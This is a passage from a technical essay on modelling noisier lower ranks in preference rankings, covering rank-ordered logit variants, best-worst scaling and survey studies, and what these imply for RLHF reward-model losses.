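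The nearest thing to this experiment is in political science. *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments* (Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis, 2026) reports two preregistered surveys in which people judged randomly generated profiles, such as political candidates who differed in age, party and experience. One survey varied whether people saw two, four or six profiles at a time. The researchers split the rankings into pairs and measured how much each attribute changed a profile's chance of winning, which doesn't require assuming a noise distribution. The effects were similar in the rankings and the direct choices. They would have been much smaller in the rankings if people had ordered most of their lists at random.

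Robinson and colleagues also compared the additional pairs with separate ratings of how strongly people felt, and concluded that those pairs reflected real preferences and not just noise. This is good evidence against the view that lower ranks are worthless. It doesn't rule out a moderate increase in noise at the lower ranks, because an average over all pairs can hide it. In a ranking of six, only 3 of the 15 pairs come entirely from the bottom three places.

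The growing noise in the Dutch rail travellers' answers is harder to attribute to the model, because each answer was a separate first choice and there were no earlier ranks for the model to ignore. The later pairs may have been more difficult to choose between, however, which could also explain the noise.

Analysts could also run a simple check on rankings they already have, by fitting the logit from the worst item upwards. If people rank consistently and the noise is symmetric, as normal noise is, the apparent decline in scale should move from the worst items to the best. In Yan and Yoo's example, the choice of the worst item would then look reliable, and the choice between the two best would have a scale of about 0.66. If people are careless about poor items, the choices among those items should still look noisy when the analyst starts with them.

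## How can a model allow for noisier lower ranks?

An analyst with one ranking per person usually can't tell why the lower ranks look noisy, but can still limit how much they distort the estimates. Within the rank-ordered logit, the analyst can do this in four ways: leave out the lower ranks, give each stage its own scale, give each stage its own coefficients, or let people differ in how far down the list they can rank. All four still assume Gumbel noise, so if the true noise has a different distribution, the correction will partly compensate for that mismatch.

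### Cutting the ranking short

The simplest correction is to keep the top *m* places and leave the other items unranked. In Stata, the analyst recodes the lower places as zero, and the program treats those items as worse than the ranked ones but not as tied with each other. The analyst can choose *m* with Chapman and Staelin's pooling test.

Discarding the lower ranks makes the estimates less precise. Vermeulen, Goos and Vandebroek derive the Fisher information of a ranking in *Rank-order conjoint experiments*, in a form that shows how much each extra step adds to it. In the earlier case with one feature and equal rewards, the first choice among nine responses carries 14% of the information in the full ranking, and the top four places carry 56%.

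Those percentages hold only if every stage is equally reliable. A stage's information is proportional to the square of its scale, so a stage with half the scale provides a quarter of the information. With the scales that Bradley and Daly estimated for the Stockholm bus service task, the top four stages would provide 86% of the information. Cutting the ranking there would lose little information, because the discarded choices were mostly noise.

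The pooling test can stop too early or too late. A ranking of nine items needs up to seven tests, and if each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 30% chance of stopping early even when the noise never changes. Stopping early only discards usable data, but missing a real change keeps ranks that bias the estimates.

The ordinary test also rejects a stage that differs only in scale, which the analyst could have corrected. The analyst can avoid this by giving the new stage a free scale when fitting the stages together. With six coefficients, a drop of more than about 5.5 in the log-likelihood then suggests that the relative weights have changed. If the drop is smaller, the analyst can probably keep the stage and adjust its scale.

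A single cutoff also ignores differences in how many items people can rank. Vijfvinkel's 2017 thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, *Modelling heterogeneity in rank-ordered data*, gives the hypothetical example of a survey in which 1% of people can rank only two of six items and the rest can rank all six. To avoid any bias, the analyst would have to cut everyone's ranking after the second item, discarding good information from 99% of the sample.

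### One scale per stage

Hausman and Ruud's alternative keeps every rank but lets the scale change. If μ_k is the scale at stage *k*, the probability of a ranking becomes

$$P(r_1 \succ r_2 \succ \dots \succ r_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{\mu_k V_{r_k}}}{\sum_{j \in S_k} e^{\mu_k V_j}}, \qquad \mu_1 = 1$$

The analyst has to fix one scale, because choices depend only on how large the values are relative to the noise. If the first scale is fixed, the coefficients describe people's first choices. The analyst then estimates the coefficients and the other K−2 scales together by maximum likelihood.

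For the four responses with exponentiated rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, suppose the scales are 1, 0.7 and 0.4. Multiplying a reward by μ is the same as raising its exponentiated value to the power μ, so

$$P(A \succ B \succ C \succ D) = \frac{4}{10} \times \frac{3^{0.7}}{3^{0.7} + 2^{0.7} + 1} \times \frac{2^{0.4}}{2^{0.4} + 1} = 0.400 \times 0.451 \times 0.569 = 0.103$$

With constant noise, the probability was 0.133. A still has a 40% chance of coming first, but the later choices are closer to even. The probability of the reverse order, DCBA, rises from 0.0095 to 0.0119.

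*A multinomial and rank-ordered logit model with inter- and intra-individual heteroscedasticity* (Castelein, Fok and Paap, 2020) applies the model to a survey in which 2,261 people in the Netherlands ranked 16 political goals, such as fighting crime and protecting freedom of speech. The estimated scale, converted from the paper's estimates of noise (its inverse), falls to 0.74 by the fifth stage, 0.50 by the tenth and 0.22 by the fifteenth. The 14 extra parameters raised the log-likelihood by 176. The researchers also let tastes vary across people according to a normal distribution, so differences in taste of that kind can't explain the decline.

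The correction made the estimated values much larger. The gap between maintaining order, the most popular goal, and taking good care of immigrants rose from 2.45 with constant noise to 4.04 with a separate scale for each stage. The goals stayed in roughly the same order.

The scales are hard to estimate when the items are about equally good, since any scale then fits almost as well as any other.

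The model can also fail when some people become careless and others don't. Castelein and colleagues tested this by simulating 1,000 people who each made 15 successive choices between two options. About a fifth began by choosing at random, and another tenth chose at random throughout. The true average coefficient was 1.00. A model with constant noise estimated it at 0.76, and one with a common scale for each choice estimated it at 0.94.

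When nobody's noise changed, the common-scale model gave 1.17, which is too high. Castelein and colleagues had rescaled its estimates to the choice that looked least noisy, and by chance that choice tended to look less noisy than it was. Fixing the scale of stage 1 in advance avoids this error.

### Different coefficients at each stage

To allow for changing priorities, the analyst can estimate a separate set of coefficients for each stage, which amounts to fitting a separate logit to each one. With six attributes and nine items, this model has 48 coefficients, compared with 13 parameters in the model that changes only the scale. The lower stages need enough data to support their own estimates.

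The harder problem is interpreting a model whose weights change between stages. Suppose that response B is one point more accurate than C, and C is one point more concise. Labelers give accuracy a weight of 1 and concision a weight of 0.5 at stage 1, then reverse the weights at stage 2. When B and C are the only responses, labelers prefer B 62% of the time. If an excellent response A joins the list and takes first place, labelers compare B and C at stage 2 and prefer C 62% of the time. Neither B nor C is better overall, because the preference depends on the stage at which labelers compare them.

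A change in scale can't do this, because multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number leaves them in the same order. B remains more likely than C to be picked at every stage, even if only slightly.

Yan and Yoo explain that separate coefficients make sense only if the person makes a fresh choice at each stage. Such a model can describe well how people fill in a survey, but it does not determine which coefficients to use afterwards. A company predicting purchases would probably use those from stage 1. A reward model has to give each response a single score, so its developers would also have to decide which coefficients to use.

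### People who can rank only part of the list

Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012), in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, divide people into groups according to how many items they can rank. Someone in group *m* orders their top *m* items as the rank-ordered logit predicts and the others completely at random. The analyst doesn't know who belongs to which group, so the likelihood averages over the groups:

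$$P(r) = \sum_{m=0}^{K-1} p_m \, \frac{1}{(K-m)!} \prod_{k=1}^{m} \frac{e^{V_{r_k}}}{\sum_{j \in S_k} e^{V_j}}$$

Here *p_m* is the share of people in group *m*, and (K−m)! is the number of ways to order the remaining items. The analyst estimates the shares along with the coefficients. Statisticians call this a latent-class model because the groups are hidden.

Suppose 30% of labelers can rank only their favourite of the four responses, 30% can rank their top two, and 40% can rank them all. The probability of ABCD in the three groups is 0.067, 0.100 and 0.133, which gives a weighted average of 0.103. The scales of 1, 0.7 and 0.4 give the same probability to three decimal places, and both approaches give DCBA a probability of 0.012. A mixture of careful and careless labelers can therefore produce almost the same ranking probabilities as a scale that declines gradually for everyone.

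Vijfvinkel used the same shares to simulate 1,000 people ranking four items. One attribute had a true coefficient of −0.75. The ordinary rank-ordered logit estimated it at −0.32, while first choices alone and the latent-class model both gave −0.76. Across all the coefficients, the latent-class model's typical errors were 11% to 21% smaller than those from first choices alone. Surveying 50% more people would reduce errors by roughly as much.

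The gain was smaller in real data. Fok and colleagues applied the model to 91 Dutch students who ranked six gaming platforms, and Milanović (2017), in *Customers' ranking inabilities in optimizing customer journeys*, reproduced almost all of their results to two decimal places. The model put 43% of the students in the group that could rank everything and 23% in the group that couldn't rank anything. The estimated effect of owning a platform on its value was 1.78 using first choices, 0.96 using the full rankings and 1.72 using the latent-class model. The standard error of this estimate fell only from 0.39 with first choices to 0.37 with the latent-class model, or to 0.35 after Milanović removed three small groups. Some estimates became less precise. For example, the standard error of the GameCube constant rose from 0.61 to 1.61.

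The model fit much better than the ordinary rank-ordered logit. Its five extra parameters raised the log-likelihood by about 18, whereas Nair and colleagues gained only 4 by giving each stage its own scale. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the differences among these students were larger than any decline from stage to stage that they had in common.

### Careless, or just unusual?

Some of the students who seemed unable to rank anything may just have had unusual tastes. Vijfvinkel ran a second simulation with people who all ranked perfectly but differed in how much they cared about one attribute. The latent-class model put 40% of them in the group that couldn't rank at all, and estimated the attribute's average coefficient at −1.22 when the true value was −0.75.

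In the example with four responses, a labeler who wants the opposite of what most people want might carefully produce the order DCBA. A careful labeler with the majority's rewards would give that order with probability 0.0095, while a random one would give it with probability 1/24, or about 0.042. Seeing DCBA therefore raises the model's odds that the dissenter is guessing by a factor of more than four.

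Castelein and colleagues let people differ both in taste and in how the noise in their rankings changes down the list. Fok and colleagues had found that 4% of people couldn't identify even their favourite political goal. That share fell to about zero once tastes could vary. The table compares several models of the same rankings, all of which let tastes vary.

| How the noise changes | Value of maintaining order | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
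|---|---|---|---|
| It stays constant | 2.45 | 135 | −62,369 |
| One scale per stage, shared by everyone | 4.04 | 149 | −62,193 |
| Each person is careful, then random | 2.82 | 150 | −62,207 |
| Each person can be careful, less careful, random, then careful again | 3.98 | 144 | −62,152 |

The model with a sudden switch from careful to random ranking fits slightly worse than the one with a shared gradual decline. The last model fits best, despite having fewer parameters than either. Its "less careful" phase has a scale of 0.44, so people seem to lose accuracy before they start guessing, if they guess at all. It also allows for people ordering their last few items carefully.

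Even people who have stopped caring may not choose at random. Milanović points out that they might copy the order of the remaining items in the survey. If everyone sees the same order, it will look like a preference in the model's estimates. The political survey avoided this by shuffling the goals for each person. Lam, Koning and Franses (2008), in *Analyzing preference rankings when there are too many alternatives*, offer a simple test of whether part of a ranking is random.

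### Putting a reward model in the likelihood

The stage-scale likelihood doesn't require *V* to be a weighted sum of attributes. A developer could replace it with the reward model's score:

$$\text{loss}(\theta, \mu) = -E\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{\mu_k r_\theta(x, y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\mu_k r_\theta(x, y_j)}}\right], \qquad \mu_1 = 1$$

The network would still score each response once, and training would adjust the scales along with the network's other parameters. Writing each scale as the exponential of an unconstrained parameter keeps it positive. For rankings of four responses, the scales add two parameters to a network that has billions of parameters.

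The scales reduce the influence of the lower ranks. When the reward model scores all four responses equally, the rank-ordered logit with constant noise pushes their scores by +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08. With scales of 1, 0.7 and 0.4, the pushes are +0.75, +0.22, −0.28 and −0.68. The gap between the pushes on the third and fourth responses shrinks from 1.0 to 0.4, so a careless choice between them distorts the scores less.

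Fixing μ₁ at 1 determines the overall size of the rewards, but estimating the other scales is harder than in a survey. A survey model uses the same coefficients for good and bad buses, so people's first choices largely determine how far apart the scores of two bad buses should be. A neural network is more flexible, so if labelers order bad responses almost at random, it can give those responses nearly equal scores and leave the scales close to 1. Enough first choices would correct this, but bad responses so rarely come first that it could take an enormous amount of data.

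To separate noise from small differences in quality, a developer could place similar responses in both strong and weak lists, or have labelers compare some poor responses directly. Fitting the scales on held-out rankings would also be sensible, because a network that has memorized its training data makes the labelers' choices look more predictable than they are.

Noise may also depend on the length of the list. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses, and the third choice from four may not be as noisy as the third choice from nine. A separate scale for every stage of every list length would mean 33 scales, one of them fixed at 1, which is still few for 33,207 prompts. With about 40 labelers, each would have ranked responses to roughly 800 prompts on average, enough to estimate how each person's noise changes from rank to rank. Most surveys have far fewer rankings per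 person.

### Why pairs are harder to correct

Labelers may settle the order of B and C with a careful first choice or a hurried last one, depending on what else is in the list. This doesn't affect the probability that they rank B above C if the noise is constant, but it does if the scale falls from 1 to 0.7 to 0.4 over successive choices.

| Result | Constant noise | Falling scale | Apparent reward difference, as a share of the true one |
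|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | 57.1% | 56.4% | 89% |
| B above C | 60.0% | 58.1% | 81% |
| C above D | 66.7% | 61.7% | 69% |

A reward model trained on these pairs would understate the difference between the two worst responses more than the difference between the two best. Adding a better response to the list would change the percentages again. No scale is correct for a dataset that records only which response the labeler preferred in each pair.

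A developer who has kept each response's original rank can do better by multiplying the reward difference in each pair by the scale of the stage at which the labeler picked the better response. If B and C are both still available at stage *k* and the labeler picks one of them, the probability that it is B is σ(μ_k(V_B − V_C)), regardless of the other options. The corrected pair loss therefore recovers the right rewards if labelers choose from the top down with independent noise at each stage. Ordinary pair splitting doesn't need that assumption when the noise is constant across stages.

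A simpler approximation is to weight the pairs by rank, multiplying each pair's *loss* by the scale instead of the reward difference inside it. When the model scores all the responses equally, both methods give the same gradients. As training continues, however, the model trained with the weighted loss still learns small reward differences from nearly even choices.

We can calculate how much of the true differences each method recovers for four responses with nearly equal rewards and scales of 1, 0.7 and 0.4.

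| Method | Share of the true difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Rank-ordered logit with constant noise | 74% |
| Split pairs, equal weights | 80% |
| Split pairs, weighted by the scale | 86% |
| First choice against each of the others | 100% |

Weighting by rank is a compromise between using the whole ranking and cutting it short. In pairwise terms, cutting the ranking at depth *m* means giving zero weight to every pair in which both responses rank below *m*. The weights should depend only on the place of the better response in each pair. If they also depend on the place of the worse response, they can bias the rewards even when the noise is constant, because the worse response's place partly reflects how good it is.

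## What do best-worst questions add or lose?

Separate scales and rank weights reduce the influence of noisy answers that people have already given. Best-worst questions avoid asking for most of those answers, because the person names only the best and the worst item in a set. A labeler with nine responses would make two choices instead of the eight that a full ranking needs.

### Airlines, features and whole tickets

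Louviere, Flynn and Marley's *Best-Worst Scaling* traces the method to 1987, when Louviere, then at the University of Alberta, wondered what people's bottom choices might add to their top ones. He tried a small version on a doctoral student, but when the student asked how it worked, he didn't know. In the first published application, from 1992, Finn and Louviere measured public concern about food safety. They found little concern among the people they surveyed, which helped avert an expensive advertising campaign to reassure the public.

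Best-worst questions take three forms. People may pick the best and worst from a list of simple objects, such as the airlines American, United, Qantas and Delta. They may pick the most and least attractive features of a single airline ticket, perhaps the direct route and the $650 fare. Or they may compare three or more complete tickets and pick the ones they are most and least likely to choose. RLHF would use the third form, with responses in place of tickets.

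Researchers often analyse the answers just by counting. In a British survey about people's capabilities in life, each person judged 16 scenarios, and each statement, such as "I am able to be completely independent", appeared in four of them. *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument* gives a statement one point each time the person picked it as best and subtracts one each time they picked it as worst, so its score can run from −4 to +4. Counting is less useful in RLHF, where a response usually appears in only one list.

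The usual argument for best-worst questions is that people find extremes easier to judge. Sawtooth Software's *What is MaxDiff?*, a guide from a company that sells survey software, makes this argument and adds that choices avoid differences in how people use rating scales. But extremes may be easier to judge simply because they differ more in quality. If the quality of nine responses follows a normal distribution, the average gap between the best two is twice the gap between the fourth and fifth. A best-worst question spares people the effort of ranking the middle responses, which are still just as hard to judge.

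### How much does one answer reveal?

The best of *K* items beats the other K−1, and the worst loses to the other K−1. Both counts include the pair formed by the best and the worst, so one answer implies the order of 2(K−1) − 1 = 2K−3 pairs. That is five of the six pairs for four responses and 15 of the 36 for nine.

Asking for the best two in order also implies 2K−3 pairs, but it doesn't carry the same information as a best-worst question. The table compares both questions with a full ranking for the earlier case of one feature and nearly equal rewards, assuming labelers follow the rank-ordered logit with constant noise.

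| Responses | Pairs implied by either question | Information from best and worst | Information from best two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 5 of 6 | 93% | 74% |
| 5 | 7 of 10 | 87% | 57% |
| 7 | 11 of 21 | 77% | 38% |
| 9 | 15 of 36 | 69% | 29% |

With nine responses, a best-worst answer leaves out more than half of the pairwise comparisons in a full ranking but less than a third of the information. Once we know which seven responses fall in the middle, their exact order adds little.

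Much of the advantage over asking for the best two comes from the asymmetry of Gumbel noise. Large random drops are rare, so last place is strong evidence that a response is bad. With normal noise, the figures are 92% against 88% for four responses and 63% against 56% for nine. Both calculations assume that people pick the worst response as carefully as the best. If they don't, asking for the best two could easily be more informative.

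People can build a full ranking by repeating the best-worst question. They pick the best and worst responses, set them aside, and do the same with the rest until they have placed everything. With nine responses, the first round settles the order of 15 pairs, and the next three rounds bring the total to 26, 33 and 36. This takes eight choices, the same number as ranking from the top. It also settles pairs no faster, since picking the best four in order settles 26 pairs, the same as two best-worst rounds.

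### Two models of the same answer

Marley and Louviere (2005), in *Some probabilistic models of best, worst, and best–worst choices*, worked out the theory of several models for these answers. The best known is *maxdiff*, short for "maximum difference", in which a person is most likely to pick the two items with the largest difference in value. If *b* is the best item and *w* the worst,

$$P(b \text{ best}, w \text{ worst}) = \frac{e^{V_b - V_w}}{\sum_{i \neq j} e^{V_i - V_j}}$$

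For the four responses with exponentiated rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the term for "A best, D worst" is 4/1 = 4. The terms for all 12 possible answers add up to 16.83, so the probability of that answer is 4/16.83 = 0.238.

A labeler can behave this way without comparing 12 combinations. Suppose they pick the best response by an ordinary logit, separately pick the worst by a logit with inverted weights, and start again if they have picked the same response twice. On each attempt, they pick A as best 40% of the time and D as worst 48% of the time, so they make both picks with probability 0.192. They also pick the same response twice 19.2% of the time, so the picks differ with probability 0.808. Dividing 0.192 by 0.808 again gives 0.238.

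The sequential model has the labeler pick the best response first and then the worst of the others:

$$P(b \text{ best}, w \text{ worst}) = \frac{e^{V_b}}{\sum_{j} e^{V_j}} \times \frac{e^{-V_w}}{\sum_{j \neq b} e^{-V_j}}$$

The probability that the labeler picks A as best and then D as worst is 4/10 × 6/11 = 0.218. If the labeler picks the worst response first, the probability of the same pair is 0.213. The rank-ordered logit gives 0.233, the sum of its probabilities for the rankings ABCD and ACBD.

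| Event | Maxdiff | Best, then worst | Rank-ordered logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A best, D worst | 0.238 | 0.218 | 0.233 |
| A best | 0.436 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| D worst | 0.535 | 0.516 | 0.551 |
| D best, A worst | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0.021 |

The name "MaxDiff" can be misleading. According to *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models* (de Palma and Kilani, 2023), most software packages that offer a MaxDiff model actually calculate the sequential model.

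In maxdiff, the best-minus-worst counts, together with the sets people saw, contain everything the model can use. This is because multiplying its probabilities over many answers adds an item's *V* to the exponent in the numerator each time someone picked it as best and subtracts it each time someone picked it as worst. *Models of best-worst choice and ranking among multiattribute options (profiles)* (2011) derives a similar set of scores for items described by several attributes.

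*Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* objects that maxdiff requires the size of differences in value to be meaningful, whereas economists often want to assume only that values can be ordered. This matters less in RLHF, because reinforcement learning averages rewards and so already depends on the size of their differences.

### Is the worst choice the best choice in reverse?

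Maxdiff and the sequential model both use the same rewards for the worst choice as for the best, with the sign reversed. With two responses this assumption must hold, since rejecting one means choosing the other. With three or more it could fail because people look for different things in a bad response than in a good one. It could also fail for someone whose judgments don't change between the two choices, if the noise isn't symmetric.

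De Palma and Kilani show how closely the two kinds of choice are connected. If everyone chooses according to a ranking, the best-choice probabilities determine the worst-choice ones. D comes last if it fails to beat A, B and C, so we start from 1, subtract its chances of beating each one, add back its chances of beating each pair, and subtract its chance of beating all three:

$$P(D \text{ worst}) = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) + \left(\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{7} + \tfrac{1}{6}\right) - \tfrac{1}{10} = 0.551$$

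A logit with inverted weights gives 0.480. This mismatch underlies Block and Marschak's impossibility result. De Palma and Kilani prove a more general version that doesn't assume the successive choices in a ranking are independent.

As with full rankings, a labeler who is equally careful throughout can therefore seem to vary in reliability. Suppose their rankings follow the rank-ordered logit with constant noise and the four responses have nearly equal rewards. If an analyst fits the sequential model to the best, the worst and then the better of the middle two, the estimated scales will be 1, 1.25 and 0.5. The worst choice will look unusually reliable and the middle one unusually noisy, as the argument about extremes predicts, even though the labeler's noise is constant.

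### One set of holidays, two ways of ranking

*Testing the stability of utility parameters in repeated best, repeated best-worst* (Giergiczny, Dekker and colleagues, 2017) compared the two ways of ranking directly. Over a month, 822 students at the University of Warsaw attended nine online sessions. In each session, they saw 16 sets of four hypothetical holidays and ranked the holidays within each set. The holidays differed in price, length, accommodation, nightlife and other features. In some sessions, students picked the best holiday, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. In others, they picked the best, then the worst, then the better of the remaining two.

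The two methods produced very similar rankings. Across the sample, the same holiday took first place in 93.8% of cases, and the whole order matched in 86.4%. Because each student saw different sets under the two methods, these figures compare how often the students as a group gave each answer, not whether one student would repeat the same ranking.

Both methods yield a complete order, so Giergiczny and colleagues could analyse every ranking as if the students had used either one. The table gives the estimated scales, with the first choice fixed at 1. The ranges cover the two groups of sessions.

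| How the analyst codes the rankings | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|
| Best, best, best | 0.83–0.84 | 0.83–0.87 |
| Best, worst, best | 1.00–1.02 | 0.56–0.57 |

The pattern depends on the coding and hardly at all on what the students did. An earlier study by Scarpa and colleagues found a high scale for worst choices and attributed it to the best-worst format making the task easier. But in the Warsaw data, the same high scale appears even when students never picked a worst holiday. Yoo (2012), in *The perceived unreliability of rank-ordered data*, similarly attributed attenuation in full rankings to the model.

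In the remaining sessions, the students could pick a best or a worst holiday at each step. They picked the best three times in a row in 73% of rankings, and began with the worst in fewer than 10%. They alternated between best and worst in only 11% of rankings, less often than one would expect if people find the two ends equally easy and the middle hard. However, a student may have spotted the worst holiday before clicking on the best, which the clicks wouldn't show.

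Neither method kept the coefficients stable across stages. Giving each stage its own coefficients, instead of only its own scale, raised the log-likelihood by 346 when students picked the best each time and by 324 when they alternated. The 38 extra parameters would add about 19 by chance. For four of the 16 features, the amount students would pay differed significantly between their first choices and the pooled data, by roughly a fifth on average. This happened with both methods, so alternating between best and worst didn't solve the problem it was meant to solve.

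### Looking for faults

Giergiczny and colleagues also analysed two British surveys in which commuters picked the best and worst of three options. When 391 people compared routes, the average delay mattered more in their best choices, while crowding and the frequency of delays mattered more in their worst ones. The researchers suggest that people may focus more on features associated with a bad experience when they pick the worst option. However, a difference in scale was enough to explain these data under a stricter test that penalizes extra parameters more heavily.

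The mirror-image assumption failed more clearly among 916 rail commuters. Their best and worst choices implied opposite preferences about Wi-Fi and ticket type, though some of those estimates weren't significant. A labeler might similarly choose the worst response because of one glaring error but the best because of its style.

Researchers disagree about whether best or worst choices are more reliable. In *Models of Sequential Evaluation in Best-Worst Choice Tasks*, Dyachenko, Reczek and Allenby (2014) analysed a national American survey about hair-care concerns. They found that people were more likely to settle on the worst item before the best, and that coefficients were larger for worst choices and for whichever choice came later. They concluded that people are surer about what they like least. Gumbel noise could explain some of this, as in the four-response calculation, but they also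 tried normal noise and found both versions plausible.

An online experiment with people who had chronic pain found the opposite. One group of 156 picked the best of three support programmes in each of 12 questions, and another group of 155 picked the worst. The scale was about 20% higher for best choices. Better information was worth about £16 to people picking the best programme and less than £9 to those picking the worst.

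A further 517 people picked both the best and worst options, and their best choices were noisier than those of people who picked only the best. They were also much less likely to behave as though they had considered every feature of the programmes. If this is right, adding a worst question can make people's best choices less reliable, and discarding the worst choices afterwards won't fix that. But the experimenters recruited this group four months before the other, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the samples.

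Hawkins, Marley and colleagues (2014), in *The best of times and the worst of times are interchangeable*, defend the mirror-image assumption. In their experiments, people picked the best option, the worst, or both. One task was to judge areas, which has a right answer that doesn't depend on taste. Giergiczny and colleagues summarize the findings as showing that a single underlying scale of value could explain best and worst choices together. Hawkins and colleagues modelled how evidence for each option builds up over time, so their test doesn't rely on the logit formula that causes problems elsewhere.

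Differences in taste can also make best and worst choices look inconsistent. Suppose half the labelers love response A and half hate it, so that its weight is 9 for the fans and 1/9 for the critics, while B and C have weights of 1 for everyone. If each labeler's worst choices exactly mirror their best ones, A will be the most popular choice for both best and worst, with 44% of the votes each time, a result that no single reward for A can produce.

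Something similar may have happened in the survey reported in *What are colorectal cancer survivors’ preferences for dietary advice?* Best and worst choices implied different values for telephone calls and group discussions, and the paper suggests that some people like these formats while others dislike them. Almost everyone except the younger men picked email as worst, so some participants may have rejected any programme that used email without considering the rest.

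*Are Best and Worst Choices Inconsistent?* reviews 119 best-worst studies in agricultural and environmental economics and finds that 114 assumed best and worst choices were consistent without testing it. Its case study separates inconsistency from differences in taste and finds that the inconsistency may affect only some respondents. If so, discarding everyone's worst choices would waste usable data.

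### Pomegranates and a place to stop

Another way to avoid unreliable lower ranks is to let each person decide where their ranking should end. An American experiment with 202 non-student shoppers tested this idea with seven products: three varieties of fresh pomegranate, two kinds of ready-to-eat pomegranate seeds, pomegranate juice and a pineapple. Participants also ranked an eighth option, "no purchase", and placed below it anything they would rather not buy.

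The method would normally let people stop ranking at the line, but in the experiment they continued to the bottom so that their choices above and below it could be compared. They ranked everything four times: at the start, after information about nutrition, after information about anti-cancer properties, and after tasting the products. Pomegranates were unfamiliar to many shoppers, so tasting gave them a chance to learn what they liked.

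Participants had a reason to rank honestly, because their rankings affected which product they might have to buy. They received $35 and also bid for the products in an auction, which set a market price close to the middle bid. At the end, one round and one product were drawn at random, with better odds for products near the top of a person's ranking, and some participants had to buy at the market price. People had less at stake in the order of their least favourite products.

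The analysis compared about 400 rankings from before and after the tasting. A logit fitted only to first choices gave the chosen product the highest probability 60.0% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing among seven options. Leaving out choices below the "no purchase" line raised this to 61.1%, the best result of any model compared. Adding more ranks made the predictions worse, although the full ranking, including last place, did slightly better than one that stopped in the middle.

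Best-worst questions did badly. A second measure is the average probability the model gave to the items people chose minus the average for the items they didn't. It was 0.309 for first choices above the line and 0.137 for best and worst choices together. Using the best two products gave better predictions than using the best and worst, even when the model allowed for differences in taste.

The predictive comparison favours first choices partly because of its design. It appears to score each model on the choices it was fitted to, and a model fitted only to first choices has to fit only one kind of choice. The small gain from the stopping point may also come from dropping people who didn't want any of the products, rather than from better data about the rest. Testing every model on the first choices of new shoppers would have been fairer.

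The stability tests are stronger evidence. The coefficients differed significantly between first and second choices (test statistic 79.8) and by much more between best and worst choices (221.8). They also differed between options ranked above and below "no purchase", but the scale differed across that line only in the full rankings. So people's priorities seemed to change more than their consistency, though differences in taste or the wrong noise distribution could produce some of the same pattern.

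InstructGPT's labelers had no equivalent of the "no purchase" option. A developer could add one by asking labelers to mark where in the ranking responses stop being acceptable, and treating the responses below that point as unranked.

### Best-worst questions or sliders?

Researchers who label text use best-worst questions to place items on a scale, such as from negative to positive. Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) note in *Baby Bear* that earlier work recommended these questions over ordinary rating scales when there are few annotations. However, they cite an estimate that a best-worst annotation takes about 4.5 times as long as assigning a category.

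Han and colleagues tested the method on Amazon product reviews. Annotators picked the most positive and most negative of four reviews, and those two became markers. Each later question showed the markers with two new reviews, and the answers sorted the new reviews into those more positive than both markers, those more negative than both, and those in between. Repeating this within each group gave nine groups and then 27. A single pass through 1,000 reviews would take about 500 questions.

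The resulting order broadly followed the reviewers' own star ratings, but so did much cheaper judgments. For 100 of the reviews, Han and colleagues collected ten annotations on a seven-point scale and ten with a slider. Both sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.881 with the star ratings. The slider order was also close to the best-worst order, and Han and colleagues recommend the slider for large datasets.

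This doesn't mean a slider is more accurate for the same money, because ten people rated each review, whereas only one answered each best-worst question. The sorting method also magnifies errors, because a review that lands in the wrong group in the first pass can never leave it. A fairer test would spend the same number of working hours on each method.

Han and colleagues then took 200 short dialogues, each with 40 possible replies (31 from chatbots and nine from people), and had annotators rate all 8,000 replies with the slider instead of best-worst questions. The number of questions is less of an obstacle in RLHF, because a developer needs to compare only responses to the same prompt, and one best-worst question per prompt would do. Ziegler and colleagues' labelers already picked the best of four responses, so they would only have had to pick the worst as well.

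### Training a reward model on the answers

A developer could split best-worst answers into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did with full rankings. Unlike splitting full rankings, this makes the differences between responses look larger than they are, because it leaves out pairs in which neither response was chosen as best or worst, and those responses tend to be close in quality.

We can calculate how much of the true differences in reward each loss would recover if labelers followed the rank-ordered logit with constant noise and those differences were small.

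| Loss | 4 responses | 9 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Maxdiff | 92% | 136% |
| Best, then worst | 112% | 148% |
| All implied pairs | 110% | 145% |
| Best against worst only | 183% | 272% |
| Rank-ordered logit, middle left unordered | 100% | 100% |

Training only on the highest- and lowest-scored responses resembles the fourth row, which exaggerates the differences most. A response that comes first has usually had good luck as well as a high reward, and one that comes last has usually had bad luck.

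If every list had the same length, the exaggeration would mostly just rescale the rewards, which is harmless. But InstructGPT's lists varied in length. With the maxdiff loss, a difference learned from a list of nine would look about one and a half times as large as the same difference from a list of four. A separate scale for each list length would correct most of this.

The method in the last row of the table avoids the problem by adding up the probabilities of every ranking that fits the answer. De Palma and Kilani's formula makes this practical by multiplying the probability that the best response ranks first by the probability that the worst response ranks last among the others. With nine responses, the sum for last place has 128 terms, which take far less computation than scoring the responses.

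## Does RLHF allow for noisier lower ranks?

The standard RLHF losses do not allow for noise that varies with rank. Some methods give the lower ranks less weight or leave them out, but usually for other reasons, such as convenience or a focus on the best response. How much this omission in the standard losses matters depends on how carefully people rank model responses and on whether errors in the learned rewards change what the policy does.

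### One scale for every rank

The InstructGPT loss treats every pair as equally noisy. Starling's developers used the rank-ordered logit with one scale for all stages, as did Katkuri and colleagues for their robot arms. The published ranking form of DPO multiplies every score by a single parameter, β, before the scores enter the logit. A developer could allow for noisier lower ranks by using a smaller β at later stages. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives a similar ranking loss, also with one scale, for SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

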